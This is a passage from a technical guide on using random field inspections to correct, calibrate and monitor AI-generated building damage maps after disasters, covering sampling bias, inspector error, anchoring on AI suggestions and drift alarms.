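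Such a map needs care as a proxy because its errors can change from one satellite image to the next. The La Guaira map that Robinson and colleagues describe covers roughly 210 square kilometres and joins five images from three companies, each processed separately. If the AI missed more damage in one image than in the others, a single trend for the whole coast would underestimate damage in the area that image covers. With enough inspections, an analyst could fit a separate trend for each image, as the Nepal study did for areas with and without radar data.

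The same map does not count rubble that falls outside a building's outline as damage to that building, so it tends to miss damaged buildings. Fitting the trend to field checks can correct for these misses if they occur at a similar rate everywhere. If they occur mostly in certain kinds of street, the trend needs another proxy, such as building height.

Later methods mostly replace kriging with Gaussian processes, a more general form of the same idea. *Dynamic post-earthquake updating of regional damage estimates using Gaussian Processes* starts from an existing earthquake risk model and updates its estimates with inspection data. Braik and Koliou (2026), in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Framework for Multi-Fidelity Sequential Updating of Spatial Fragility Fields*, add AI damage grades, using the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, as a case study.

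The researchers began with a rough model of the wind, then updated it with an AI's damage grades for 80% of the buildings, added in eight batches. In some runs, they deliberately made the starting model's tornado far too wide or left it out. The other 20% of the buildings received no grades until the end. When the batches were scattered at random, the tornado's path appeared among these ungraded buildings after 10 to 20% of the updates, even when the starting model had no tornado. When each batch came from one part of the city, the full path appeared only after around 80%. The uncertainty stayed highest along the edges of the path, where a small difference in wind speed determines whether a house is badly damaged.

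But this experiment used AI grades in place of field surveys. Braik and Koliou scored the map by how well it agreed with the AI's grades for the remaining buildings, and they caution that this does not measure accuracy. If the AI had missed a certain kind of damage throughout Joplin, the method would have spread the error to neighbouring buildings and still scored well. The experiment therefore supports scattering the observations, but it does not show how well a few inspections can correct an AI map.

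The Turkish earthquakes of February 2023 could provide a direct test. *Multiclass Post-Earthquake Building Assessment Integrating High-Resolution Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery* (Singh, Hoskere and Milillo, 2024) matched satellite images of individual buildings to damage grades from Türkiye's environment ministry and trained a model on those grades. The test would instead use an AI that had never seen Turkish data. An analyst would fit the trend and the residuals to a few hundred of the ministry's grades, then compare the resulting map with the remaining grades.

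## Checks made in the wrong places, and checks that are wrong

The corrected totals so far depend on the assumption that inspectors visit randomly chosen buildings and grade them correctly. After a real earthquake, landslides close roads, and teams head for places where they expect damage. Inspectors also make mistakes, especially when they work quickly from the street.

### Inspecting whatever the roads allow

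Suppose half of the district's 16,000 unflagged buildings stand by passable roads and the other 8,000 are hard to reach. The AI missed severe damage in 4% of the roadside buildings and 16% of the hard-to-reach ones, which makes 320 + 1,280 = 1,600 misses, as before. The team inspects 80 randomly drawn flagged buildings and 320 unflagged ones, all by passable roads.

The team's estimate averages 4,000 × 75% + 16,000 × 4% = 3,640 severely damaged buildings, with a 95% interval of ±510. The upper end, about 4,150, is below the true 4,600. Ten times as many inspections of the same kind would narrow the interval to ±160 around the same wrong figure. Even if the team inspected all 8,000 roadside buildings and applied the miss rate found there to the rest, its estimate would still be 960 too low.

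Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks such an error into three factors:

error of the sample average = ρ · √((1 − *f*) / *f*) · σ.

Here *f* is the share of items in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and ρ is the correlation between an item's true value and whether it is in the sample. The formula is exact for any sample, random or not. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√*N* for a population of *N* items.

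For the unflagged buildings, *f* is 2%, σ is 0.3 and the error is −6 percentage points, so ρ is only −0.029. Yet the estimate from the 320 roadside inspections is no more accurate than one from 25 randomly chosen unflagged buildings, which would also typically miss by 6 points.

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. A large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The typical error is 2.5 percentage points, while the usual formula would give a margin of error below 0.1 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

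Population size also matters when the sample isn't random. It hardly affects the standard error of a random sample, but if ρ stays fixed, a non-random sample's error grows with √*N* relative to that of a random sample of the same size. In the survey data, the actual Trump vote tended to fall further outside the usual intervals in states with more voters. A sample that includes nearly everyone avoids this problem, but *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) warns that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a smaller sample.

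### Making remote visits part of the plan

The safest remedy is to put the remote buildings in a separate stratum before inspections begin. If remote visits are expensive, the team can give these buildings a low inclusion probability, as long as it is known and above zero. With 80 flagged, 240 roadside and 80 remote inspections, the estimate averages 4,600 with an interval of ±770. This interval is wider than ±510, but it contains the true value as often as it should, provided that inspectors don't replace remote houses with easier ones near the road.

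### Repairing a roadside sample afterwards

If the team already has its 320 roadside results, it can try to reweight them by traits it knows for every building. Suppose a map shows that 6,400 of the unflagged buildings are on steep ground and 9,600 are on flat ground, and that the miss rate is 22% on steep ground and 2% on flat ground. Steep ground holds 10% of the roadside buildings and 70% of the remote ones.

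The sample then contains about 32 steep-ground buildings, 7 of them damaged, and 288 flat-ground buildings, 6 of them damaged. Each steep-ground building represents 200 buildings, and each flat-ground building about 33. The weighted count is 7 × 200 + 6 × 33, or about 1,600 misses, which is right. But the interval for the district's total grows to about ±1,000, because about 1,400 of those misses are estimated from only 32 buildings.

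Reweighting assumes that roadside and remote buildings on equally steep ground have the same miss rate. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", which is confusing because the missing checks are far from a random sample. The assumption requires only that, among buildings with the same traits, whether a building was checked is unrelated to damage. If no roadside building stood on steep ground, the team would have no checks from steep ground to reweight and would have to assume a miss rate there.

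A doubly robust estimator adds a second safeguard. Like the active inference estimator, it combines predictions for all buildings with weighted residuals from the checked ones. But its predictions can also use traits such as slope, and the team has to estimate each building's chance of being checked because nobody set it in advance.

If the predictions are right for each kind of building, the residuals average zero and wrong weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the residuals correct bad predictions. For the unflagged buildings, the estimated number of misses would average:

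| Predictions used | Weights based on slope | Same weight for every building |
|---|---|---|
| 22% on steep ground, 2% on flat | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 0% everywhere, like the AI's flags | 1,600 | 640 |

The lower right cell is standard PPI applied to a roadside sample. As Song and colleagues explain, standard PPI assumes that every item is equally likely to be checked, so it lacks this double protection. They describe newer versions that let the probability of a check vary with an item's known traits, and one that also estimates that probability from the data.

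The name "doubly robust" can make the method sound safer than it is, because its predictions and weights use the same traits. Suppose slope explains only part of the difference between roadside and remote miss rates. Roadside miss rates are 13% on steep ground and 3% on flat, while remote rates are 19% and 9%. The overall rates are still 4% for roadside and 16% for remote, but reweighting by slope and the doubly robust estimator now both give 1,120 misses. The resulting total of 4,120 removes only half of the original error, and the other half can't be detected from the roadside data.

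### Drones and telephone calls

Drones can reach villages that cars can't, but they provide another image instead of an on-site inspection. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared the damage labels people had assigned to 15,814 buildings from drone images and from satellite images after three hurricanes. The labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20% relative to the drone labels.

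Drone images are much sharper than the satellite images, with pixels of 2 to 5 centimetres rather than 30 to 80. Manzini and colleagues still do not treat them as ground truth, because they had no ground inspections and flood damage may not be visible from above. They also cite Lake Charles, Louisiana, where agencies used drone images instead of ground inspections after Hurricane Laura. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were torn down as a result. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters.

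A drone is therefore best used as a second proxy. The team can fly it over buildings that inspectors also visit, measure its errors there and use them to correct the results from the remote area. Suppose the drone detects 63% of severe damage, as the oblique photographs of Port-au-Prince did. A drone survey of the remote unflagged buildings would give a miss rate of about 10% instead of 16%, and dividing by 0.63 would recover the 16%. This assumes that the drone works equally well on remote buildings. The 63% also has to be measured on unflagged buildings, because damage that the AI couldn't see from above is probably harder than average for a drone to see too.

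Telephone calls have the opposite weakness. A resident can report a cracked column that no camera shows, but people whose homes have collapsed are less likely to answer. If 30% of households in severely damaged remote buildings answer and 60% of the others do, the damaged share among those who answer is 8.7%, although the true share is 16%. More calls would not correct this, and neither would reweighting by slope if the damage itself keeps people from answering.

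### When damage decides what gets checked

The same thing happens on the ground when rubble from collapsed buildings blocks the street leading to them. The chance of a check then depends on what the team wants to measure, even among buildings with identical traits. Statisticians call this "missing not at random".

Song and colleagues tested this case with 46,418 housing records for which they knew the true prices. They made homes in the top fifth by price ten times as likely as the others to have their price treated as known, then estimated how price relates to income, night-time lights and road length. All six methods gave biased results. Five were versions of PPI or close relatives, and the sixth was the classical method, which uses only the known prices. Discarding the AI therefore doesn't remove the bias, because all six methods rely on the same skewed checks.

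This problem is also hard to detect. The team can compare the traits of checked and unchecked buildings, and a large difference is a warning. But similar traits do not show that the damage is similar, and Song and colleagues stress that the team must justify this assumption using how the checks were made and knowledge of the place.

If nobody can reach an area, the team can report bounds instead of a single figure. If the team can't check any of the 8,000 remote unflagged buildings, anywhere from none to all of them could be severely damaged. Adding the 3,000 damaged buildings in the flagged group and the 320 by the road gives a total between 3,320 and 11,320, before accounting for sampling error. This range requires no assumption about the remote area, but it is far too wide to plan with.

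A stated assumption can narrow the range. If engineers are confident that the remote miss rate is between one and five times the roadside rate, the total lies between 3,640 (the naive estimate) and 4,920. The team can also give totals for several multiples, such as 3,960 if the remote rate is twice the roadside rate and 4,600 if it is four times, and let people who know the valley judge which is plausible.

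Bounds are much more useful when only a few checks are missing. Suppose the team draws a random sample of 320 unflagged buildings, reaches 300 of them and finds 26 misses. Each sampled building represents 50 unflagged buildings, so the misses add 1,300 to the total and the 20 buildings the team could not reach add between 0 and 1,000. With the 3,000 flagged buildings, the total is between 4,300 and 5,300. Reaching ten of the 20 by helicopter would halve the width of that range, and the team can work out beforehand whether that is worth the flight.

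### What inspectors record

Even with a perfectly drawn sample, the results depend on how thoroughly the buildings were inspected. *A unified framework for post-disaster hazard and structural assessment data collection* (Alam, Kijewski-Correa and colleagues, 2025) describes the three levels of assessment in ATC-20, a widely used US guide to inspecting buildings after earthquakes. A rapid assessment usually takes under 30 minutes and mostly covers the outside, so it can miss the same hidden damage that a satellite misses. A detailed assessment takes several hours and includes the inside, and an engineering assessment can take a week or more.

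The definition of damage also varies. The scales that Alam and colleagues review have between four and seven levels, and some use words while others use percentages. Boundaries can be vague even within a single scale. In Los Angeles County's *Building Damage Reference Guide*, small pieces of fallen plaster put a masonry building in grade 1, and "fairly large pieces" put it in grade 2. This hardly affects a count of severely damaged buildings, but a count of all "damaged" buildings could change a great deal if one inspector starts counting at grade 1 and another at grade 2. The AI and the inspectors also need the same cut-off. Otherwise the residuals include differences in definition as well as the AI's errors.

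Buildings also change between the satellite image and the visit. Suppose an aftershock halfway through the survey severely damages 2% of the buildings that were still sound. The true total rises from 4,600 to about 4,910, but a survey with half its inspections before the aftershock and half after would give about 4,750 on average, which is wrong for both dates. Repairs and demolitions lower the estimate instead, because a late visit may find a sound wall or an empty lot where the image showed a ruin.

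Inspection forms can help separate these effects. CALBO, an association of Californian building officials, instructs inspectors to record the date and time so that officials can decide which buildings to re-inspect after a large aftershock. An analyst can use the dates to estimate the totals before and after the aftershock separately. The form also records whether the inspector went inside.

### Training and disagreement

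Good measurements of how often two inspectors disagree about the same building are hard to find. In *A Framework for Characterizing Uncertainty Factors in Postdisaster Structural Performance Assessment Data*, Tomiczek, Helgeson and colleagues write that studies rarely consider how damage ratings vary with the survey method, its timing and the people involved. Surveyor training is also uneven, and Silva and colleagues list the lack of training protocols among the gaps in current practice.

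Alam and colleagues offer indirect evidence from two deployments of their inspection apps. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, a team supervised by one of the researchers assessed 273 buildings and filled in 77.9% of the basic form on average. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, a five-member team that didn't know the app well assessed 322 buildings without such supervision and filled in 37.9%.

Alam and colleagues attribute much of this gap to unfamiliarity with the app, though the second team also had a large area to cover and a different kind of disaster to assess. The result shows how complete the teams' records were, but not how accurate. Both teams filled in the overall damage grade every time because the app required it, but nobody tested whether a second inspector would have chosen the same grade.

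### Correcting for inspectors' errors

If a team knows how often its inspectors are wrong, it can correct the share of damaged buildings they report. Sensitivity is the share of truly damaged buildings that inspectors grade as damaged, and specificity is the share of undamaged buildings that they grade as undamaged. If the true share is *p*, the observed share will average

observed = sensitivity · *p* + (1 − specificity) · (1 − *p*).

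Solving for *p* gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose inspectors grade 25% of a random sample of buildings as severely damaged, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected share is (0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%. Inspectors are more likely to misgrade a severely damaged building than any other, but the observed share is still too high because the other buildings are much more common.

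In the district, the same inspectors would report about 4,910 severely damaged buildings instead of 4,600. The errors are larger within each group:

| | True number damaged | Average number reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 2,750 |
| Unflagged | 1,600 | 2,160 |
| Total | 4,600 | 4,910 |

A third of the misses inspectors report among unflagged buildings would be the inspectors' own false alarms. The team would therefore underestimate the AI's precision and overestimate its miss rate.

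The correction widens the interval. For 400 random inspections without the AI, it grows from ±825 to about ±990, even if the team knows the inspectors' error rates exactly. The team usually has to estimate these rates by having engineers thoroughly re-examine some buildings. If the engineers re-examine only 50 undamaged buildings, uncertainty about specificity adds a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 2.5 points from the sample itself.

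Specificity matters most when damage is uncommon. In the 25% example, lowering specificity from 95% to 90% changes the corrected share from 23.5% to 18.8%. The corrected share can even be negative. If inspectors report damage in 3% of a suburb's buildings, a specificity of 95% gives −2.4%. Either this is due to chance in the sample or inspectors make fewer false alarms there than the team assumed. The error rates should come from similar buildings and from inspectors working under the same conditions, including whether they have seen the AI's answer.

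### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Much of the evidence on AI suggestions comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

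False reassurance may be the bigger danger for damage surveys, because most of the district's buildings are unflagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another mammography study, in which the median reader found 39% of cancers when the AI had missed them, down from 71%. Readers also spent less time looking where the lesions were. False alarms also affected inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They called 19 of 30 harmless scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when it marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers' assessments did not change, though 30 readings are too few to rule out a smaller effect.

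People checking an AI's work also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the definitions to notice. Similarly, a damage inspector can grade a building that has plainly collapsed more easily than one that is just over the line between two grades.

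Beck and colleagues also varied the task. People who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. An inspection form that requires three photographs only when the inspector disagrees with the map would probably discourage disagreement in the same way. In the study, a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and people with a more favourable view of AI overlooked more of its errors.

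When checkers see the AI's answers first, anchoring makes the AI look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotations from community discussions by theme. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when judged against labels from people who had worked without help, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions also raised the share of them that all five annotators applied, from 8% to as much as 38%, so agreement among checkers who have all seen the same suggestion is weak evidence that it is right. The themes were open to interpretation, and the effect may be smaller for clearer judgments, such as whether a house has collapsed.

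Suppose inspectors in the district see the AI's flag and accept it in half of the cases where it is wrong. Half of the nonzero residuals become zero, and the average correction falls from 600 buildings to 300. The difference estimator's total then averages 4,300 instead of 4,600, and its interval shrinks from ±704 to about ±500. The AI would appear to be right about 93.5% of buildings instead of 87%.

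### Blind checks

The remedy is for inspectors to grade each building without knowing the AI's grade. The team gives them one list of addresses that mixes flagged and unflagged buildings, and keeps the AI's map off their phones. They still need to know about dangers such as gas leaks, but those warnings should not come from the AI's damage grades.

Once an inspector has submitted a grade, the app can show the AI's answer and ask for a second look. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomized experiment with trainee teachers, supports this order. But the first grade has to be locked, because wrong AI feedback can still mislead people who have already made their own judgment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people judged X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised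 accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, and by 9.6 points among students.

A second look can therefore improve the decision about a building, but the residual should still be based on the locked first grade. This is because inspectors who take a second look only when they disagree with the AI can correct only the mistakes that caused a disagreement, so any mistakes they share with the AI stay in the data. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the advice was right.

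### Two inspections of one building

A second visit to the same building uses up a visit that could have gone to a new one. For a total, the new building is usually the better choice. If *m* random buildings each receive *r* independent inspections, the variance of the average is

(*B* + *W* / *r*) / *m*,

where *B* is the variance between buildings and *W* is the variance between inspections of the same building. Repeat inspections reduce only *W*, while new buildings reduce both. With 400 inspections at equal cost, it is therefore always better to inspect 400 buildings once than 200 buildings twice.

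Inspecting each building twice can be better than inspecting it once if travel takes long enough. If reaching a building takes time *t* and each inspection takes time *s*, two inspections are better when *t* / *s* is greater than 2*B* / *W*. For inspectors with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, *B* is about 0.128 and *W* about 0.057, so the journey has to take more than about 4.5 times as long as an inspection. With ten-minute inspections, that means a journey of more than about 45 minutes. Using the AI's map lowers this to about 28 minutes, because the map accounts for some of the variation between buildings but none of the inspectors' errors.

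A few repeat inspections are also worthwhile because they show how reliable the inspectors are, which single visits can't, however many there are. With the same error rates, two independent inspectors would disagree about 11.5% of the district's buildings. If the team sends a second inspector to 40 randomly chosen buildings, it should expect four or five disagreements. Half the disagreement rate is an estimate of *W*, but it doesn't include errors that both inspectors make. Two inspectors who stay on the pavement will both miss cracked columns inside a building, so some of the repeat visits should be detailed inspections by engineers.

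Repeat inspections are most valuable when a mistake about one building has serious consequences. Suppose the authorities demolish every flagged building that an inspector confirms as severely damaged. Inspectors will confirm 2,750 of the 4,000 flagged buildings, including 50 that are not severely damaged. Requiring a second inspector to confirm each of the 2,750 would reduce the number of wrongful demolitions to two or three, but it would also leave another 270 dangerous, severely damaged buildings standing.

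If a wrongful demolition costs $40,000 and a ruin left standing costs $4,000, as before, the second round saves about $820,000, or roughly $300 per inspection. The saving depends on the two inspectors making their mistakes independently, so the second should not see the first one's grade, and neither should see the AI's.

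## Recalibrating the AI's probabilities and watching for drift

In the demolition example, every flagged building had the same 25% chance of being a false alarm. Many AI systems instead give each building its own probability, such as "80% likely to be severely damaged", which a team can use directly in its decisions. This works only if the probabilities match what inspectors find, so that about 80% of the buildings rated 80% likely are in fact severely damaged, and if they stay accurate after another aftershock or in another valley.

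### A correct total from wrong probabilities

A system is calibrated if, for any probability *p*, a share *p* of the buildings it assigns that probability are severely damaged. For example, about 80 of every 100 buildings assigned a probability of 80% should be severely damaged.

Suppose the AI in the invented district gives each flagged building a probability of 95% and each unflagged building 5%. These sum to 3,800 + 800 = 4,600, the true total. But the true shares are 75% and 10%, so both probabilities are wrong and the errors happen to cancel.

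They don't cancel in a decision about one building. If the chance of a false alarm were 5%, demolishing a flagged building would have an expected loss of $2,000, compared with $3,800 for leaving it standing, so the authorities would demolish it. The true chance is 25%, and at that rate, as calculated earlier, they should leave it standing.

A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a system that gives the overall average for every input can be calibrated. If 23% of 20,000 buildings were damaged, an AI that gave each building a 23% chance of damage would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the damaged ones.

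### Fifty checks at one score

Suppose inspectors visit 50 randomly chosen buildings that the AI scored at about 80%, and find 30 of them (60%) severely damaged. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable in small samples than the usual one, gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. A calibrated system would produce a result this low only about once in 1,000 samples, so the AI is almost certainly overconfident at this score, though it is much less clear by how much. Repeating the check for ten ranges of scores would take 500 inspections, more than the district's budget allows.

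Recalibration with a simple curve gets around this by using all the checks at once. Platt scaling works with log odds, *L*(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and adjusts them with two parameters:

*L*(new probability) = *a* + *b* · *L*(old probability).

A value of *b* below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and *a* shifts all of them up or down. In the district, *a* = −0.55 and *b* = 0.56 turn 95% into 75% and 5% into 10%. The same curve would turn a score of 80% into 56%, even if nobody had checked a building with that score.

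Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number, *T*. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) explains that this never changes which answer is more likely. A single *T* couldn't correct the district's probabilities, because the flagged buildings need a *T* of 2.7 and the unflagged ones need 1.3.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists isotonic regression among the more flexible methods. It can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. The result is usually a staircase, and the height of each step depends only on the checks near that score. The variance of the recalibrated probabilities is roughly *k* · *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*, where *k* is the number of parameters, *p* the true share, and *n* the number of checks. With 100 checks and a true share of about 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a two-parameter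 curve and about 15 for a staircase with ten steps.

A flexible curve becomes worthwhile with many more checks, because the simple one may have the wrong shape. Suppose 3% of the buildings with the lowest scores have collapsed under intact roofs. The two-parameter curve above turns a score of 0.1% into about 1% and keeps falling towards zero for lower scores. A flexible curve such as a staircase could level off at 3%. Neither curve would show which of those buildings had collapsed.

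### Answer sets with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction uses checked cases in another way. It gives each new building a set of possible answers, and the set contains the true answer with a probability that the team chooses, such as 90%:

1. For each of 99 randomly checked buildings, record the probability that the AI gave to the wrong answer.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
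3. For a new building, keep every answer to which the AI gives at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

A building with an 80% probability of severe damage gets the single answer "severely damaged", and one at 10% gets "not severely damaged". A building at 60% keeps both answers, so it needs an inspector. The method works because the new building's number is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when it is added to the other 99, and the set of answers includes the correct one for 90 of those ranks. This is true even if the AI's probabilities aren't calibrated.

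The argument works only if the checked and new buildings are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for another would not change the probabilities of what the team observes. Drawing buildings at random from the current map ensures this, but checking 99 roadside buildings or reusing checks from an earlier earthquake does not.

The 90% is also an average over all buildings. The sets could contain the truth for 98% of the district's sound buildings and only 63% of the severely damaged ones. Setting separate limits for damaged and undamaged buildings solves this, but a random sample of 99 would include only about 23 damaged buildings to set their limit.

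### Moving to a new disaster

Damage-mapping tools are nearly always used on disasters that were not in their training data. For example, CLARKE, which grades damage in drone images, was trained on more than 21,000 houses from ten disasters, according to Texas A&M (2026), and will next be used on a new one.

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes changes in the share of damaged buildings from changes in what damage looks like. A change in the share alone is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose the district's AI moves to a similar district where only 1,000 of 20,000 buildings are severely damaged. It still flags 65% of the severely damaged buildings and 6.5% of the others, so its ability to detect damage hasn't changed. But it now raises 1,234 false alarms for 652 correct flags, and its precision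 falls from 75% to 35%. The miss rate also falls, from 10% to 2%. Changing *a* alone would recalibrate the probabilities, and the team could estimate it from a modest number of random checks.

A change in appearance is harder to correct. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that tested models on this problem. Teams had to outline each building and grade it as intact, damaged or destroyed, using an optical image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. They trained their models on 14 disasters, and the final test used two others, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

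On new images of the familiar disasters, the best score was 0.513 out of 1. On the two unfamiliar ones it was 0.182, and the team that had led on familiar disasters fell to 0.069. The teams' rankings on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.35, so success on past disasters was a poor guide to which system would do best on a new one. The score also penalises badly drawn outlines, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the damage grades. The winning team raised its own score from 0.11 to 0.18 without any local labels, by adjusting thresholds for each scene, training on its own predictions for the new images and combining models.

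Calibration also worsened when Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other degradation. The models became less accurate but remained too confident. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per dataset, made no useful difference on the degraded images, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Recalibration therefore needs ground-truth checks from the new disaster. Singh and colleagues describe a related problem with a radar method. Its damage probabilities run from 0 to 1 after both weak and strong earthquakes, so users have to set new thresholds from each event's ground truth.

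### How many local labels are enough

Analysts who use Microsoft's HASTE train a small new model for each disaster, as the lab did for Mandalay. Robinson and colleagues tested how many labels this takes. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen damaged building receives a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 1% of the available labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best versions reached 0.84. With 5% they reached 0.88, matching a conventional network trained on every label from all the disasters, and with 10% they reached 0.91.

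A few dozen to a few hundred local labels can give a good ranking, but they don't guarantee calibrated probabilities. The test didn't measure calibration, and its labels came from people reading images. Field results from the same approach vary widely. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, the map identified 80% of the damaged buildings, with a precision of 86%. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, an independent study of health facilities found that the lab's map had identified only 43% of the damaged facilities.

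Retraining only the parts of a system that assess damage also reduces the number of labels needed. SIREN, the system in *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026), keeps its building and road detection unchanged and needed fewer labelled scenes than fully retrained models to reach the same accuracy.

### Ten checks a day

Drift is a change in the AI's pattern of errors over time or from place to place. Suppose the AI updates the district's map after every satellite pass, and the team inspects ten unflagged buildings a day, drawn at random from the latest map. At the usual miss rate of 10%, the team finds one miss a day on average. If the rate doubles to 20%, it finds two on average, but it could easily find two in a day by chance at the usual rate.

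A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence across days. The team starts a counter at zero, adds 6 points for every miss and subtracts 1 for every building the AI got right. The counter never goes below zero, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 30. The points reflect how strongly each result favours a 20% miss rate over a 10% one. A miss is twice as likely at the higher rate, while a correct result is only slightly less likely.

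| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the miss rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Four misses in one day | 78 days | 8 days |
| Counter reaches 30 | 92 days | 6 days |
| Counter reaches 40 | 304 days | 9 days |

The choice between thresholds of 30 and 40 depends on how much harm false and late alarms do. A false alarm takes inspectors away from other work and may leave dispatchers without a map for a day or two. When an alarm comes late, people keep relying on a map that misses twice as many damaged buildings. If the miss rate doubles about once every 100 days, the higher threshold is better only when a false alarm does more harm than about three days of using the bad map.

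Spreading the checks out also matters. Cao (2026) proves in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that when checks are scarce and follow a schedule based only on earlier results, the delay in detecting a change is the sum of the time needed to gather evidence and the wait for the next check. A team that does all 70 of its weekly inspections on Monday may wait almost a week for its first sign of a change that happens on Monday night.

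The images are available at once and could show that something has changed, such as a new sensor or an unfamiliar type of roof, but the change may not make the AI less accurate. Cao applied a model of Californian incomes to Washington, DC, and to South Dakota, where the input data differed from California's by similar amounts. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses a change in the inputs only as a reason to check more cases, and raises an alarm only on the results of those checks. The drawback is that a harmless change can trigger checks of nearly every case.

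### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage when a team calculates it once, at a time planned in advance. If the team instead recalculates it as results come in and acts the first time it excludes the old miss rate, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19% with ten evenly spaced calculations, and to about 32% with 50.

Confidence sequences are intervals that stay valid however often the analyst looks at the data, and they can be built from bets. One such bet starts with $1, which is doubled after every miss and multiplied by 8/9 after every correct result. The bet is fair if the miss rate is 10%, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, so a team that raises an alarm at $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. To get a confidence sequence, the analyst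 runs a bet like this against every possible miss rate and keeps the rates whose bets have never reached $20.

This protection makes the alarm slow after a long quiet period. After 100 checks with the usual ten misses, the $1 has shrunk to less than 3 cents. If the miss rate then doubles, the bet needs about 150 more checks to reach $20. The CUSUM needs about 61 because its counter cannot fall below zero, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

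*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence sequences with PPI, using AI labels for unchecked cases to shorten the intervals. The alarm sounds when the lower confidence limit for the average error since launch exceeds the upper confidence limit for the original error plus a tolerance. An average since launch reacts slowly to late changes. If an AI's error rate is 13% for 50 days and 26% for the next ten, the average rises only to about 15%.

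### When the checks find nothing

If *n* checks in a stratum find no misses, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 60 checks of unflagged buildings find no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. Finding one miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/*n*.

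### Deciding before the alarm

An alarm doesn't tell the team what to do, and people who depend on a map will find reasons to keep using it. The team should write down its responses beforehand. For the district, they could be:

| What the checks show | Response |
|---|---|
| The counter stays below 30 | Continue, with ten random checks a day |
| Misses or false alarms have become more common everywhere, but flagged buildings are still much more often damaged than unflagged ones | Recalibrate the probabilities and correct the total again |
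| The extra errors are in one valley, one satellite image or one type of building | Restrict the map by treating that part as unmapped |
| Precision minus miss rate has fallen from 65 points to below 20 | Withdraw the map, and return to an earlier version or to inspections alone |

The counter covers only misses, so after an alarm the team should first check a larger random sample of flagged and unflagged buildings, perhaps 50 of each. It should also find out whether the buildings have changed rather than the AI. The aftershock in the earlier example would raise the old map's miss rate to nearly 12%, and the remedy would be a new satellite image.

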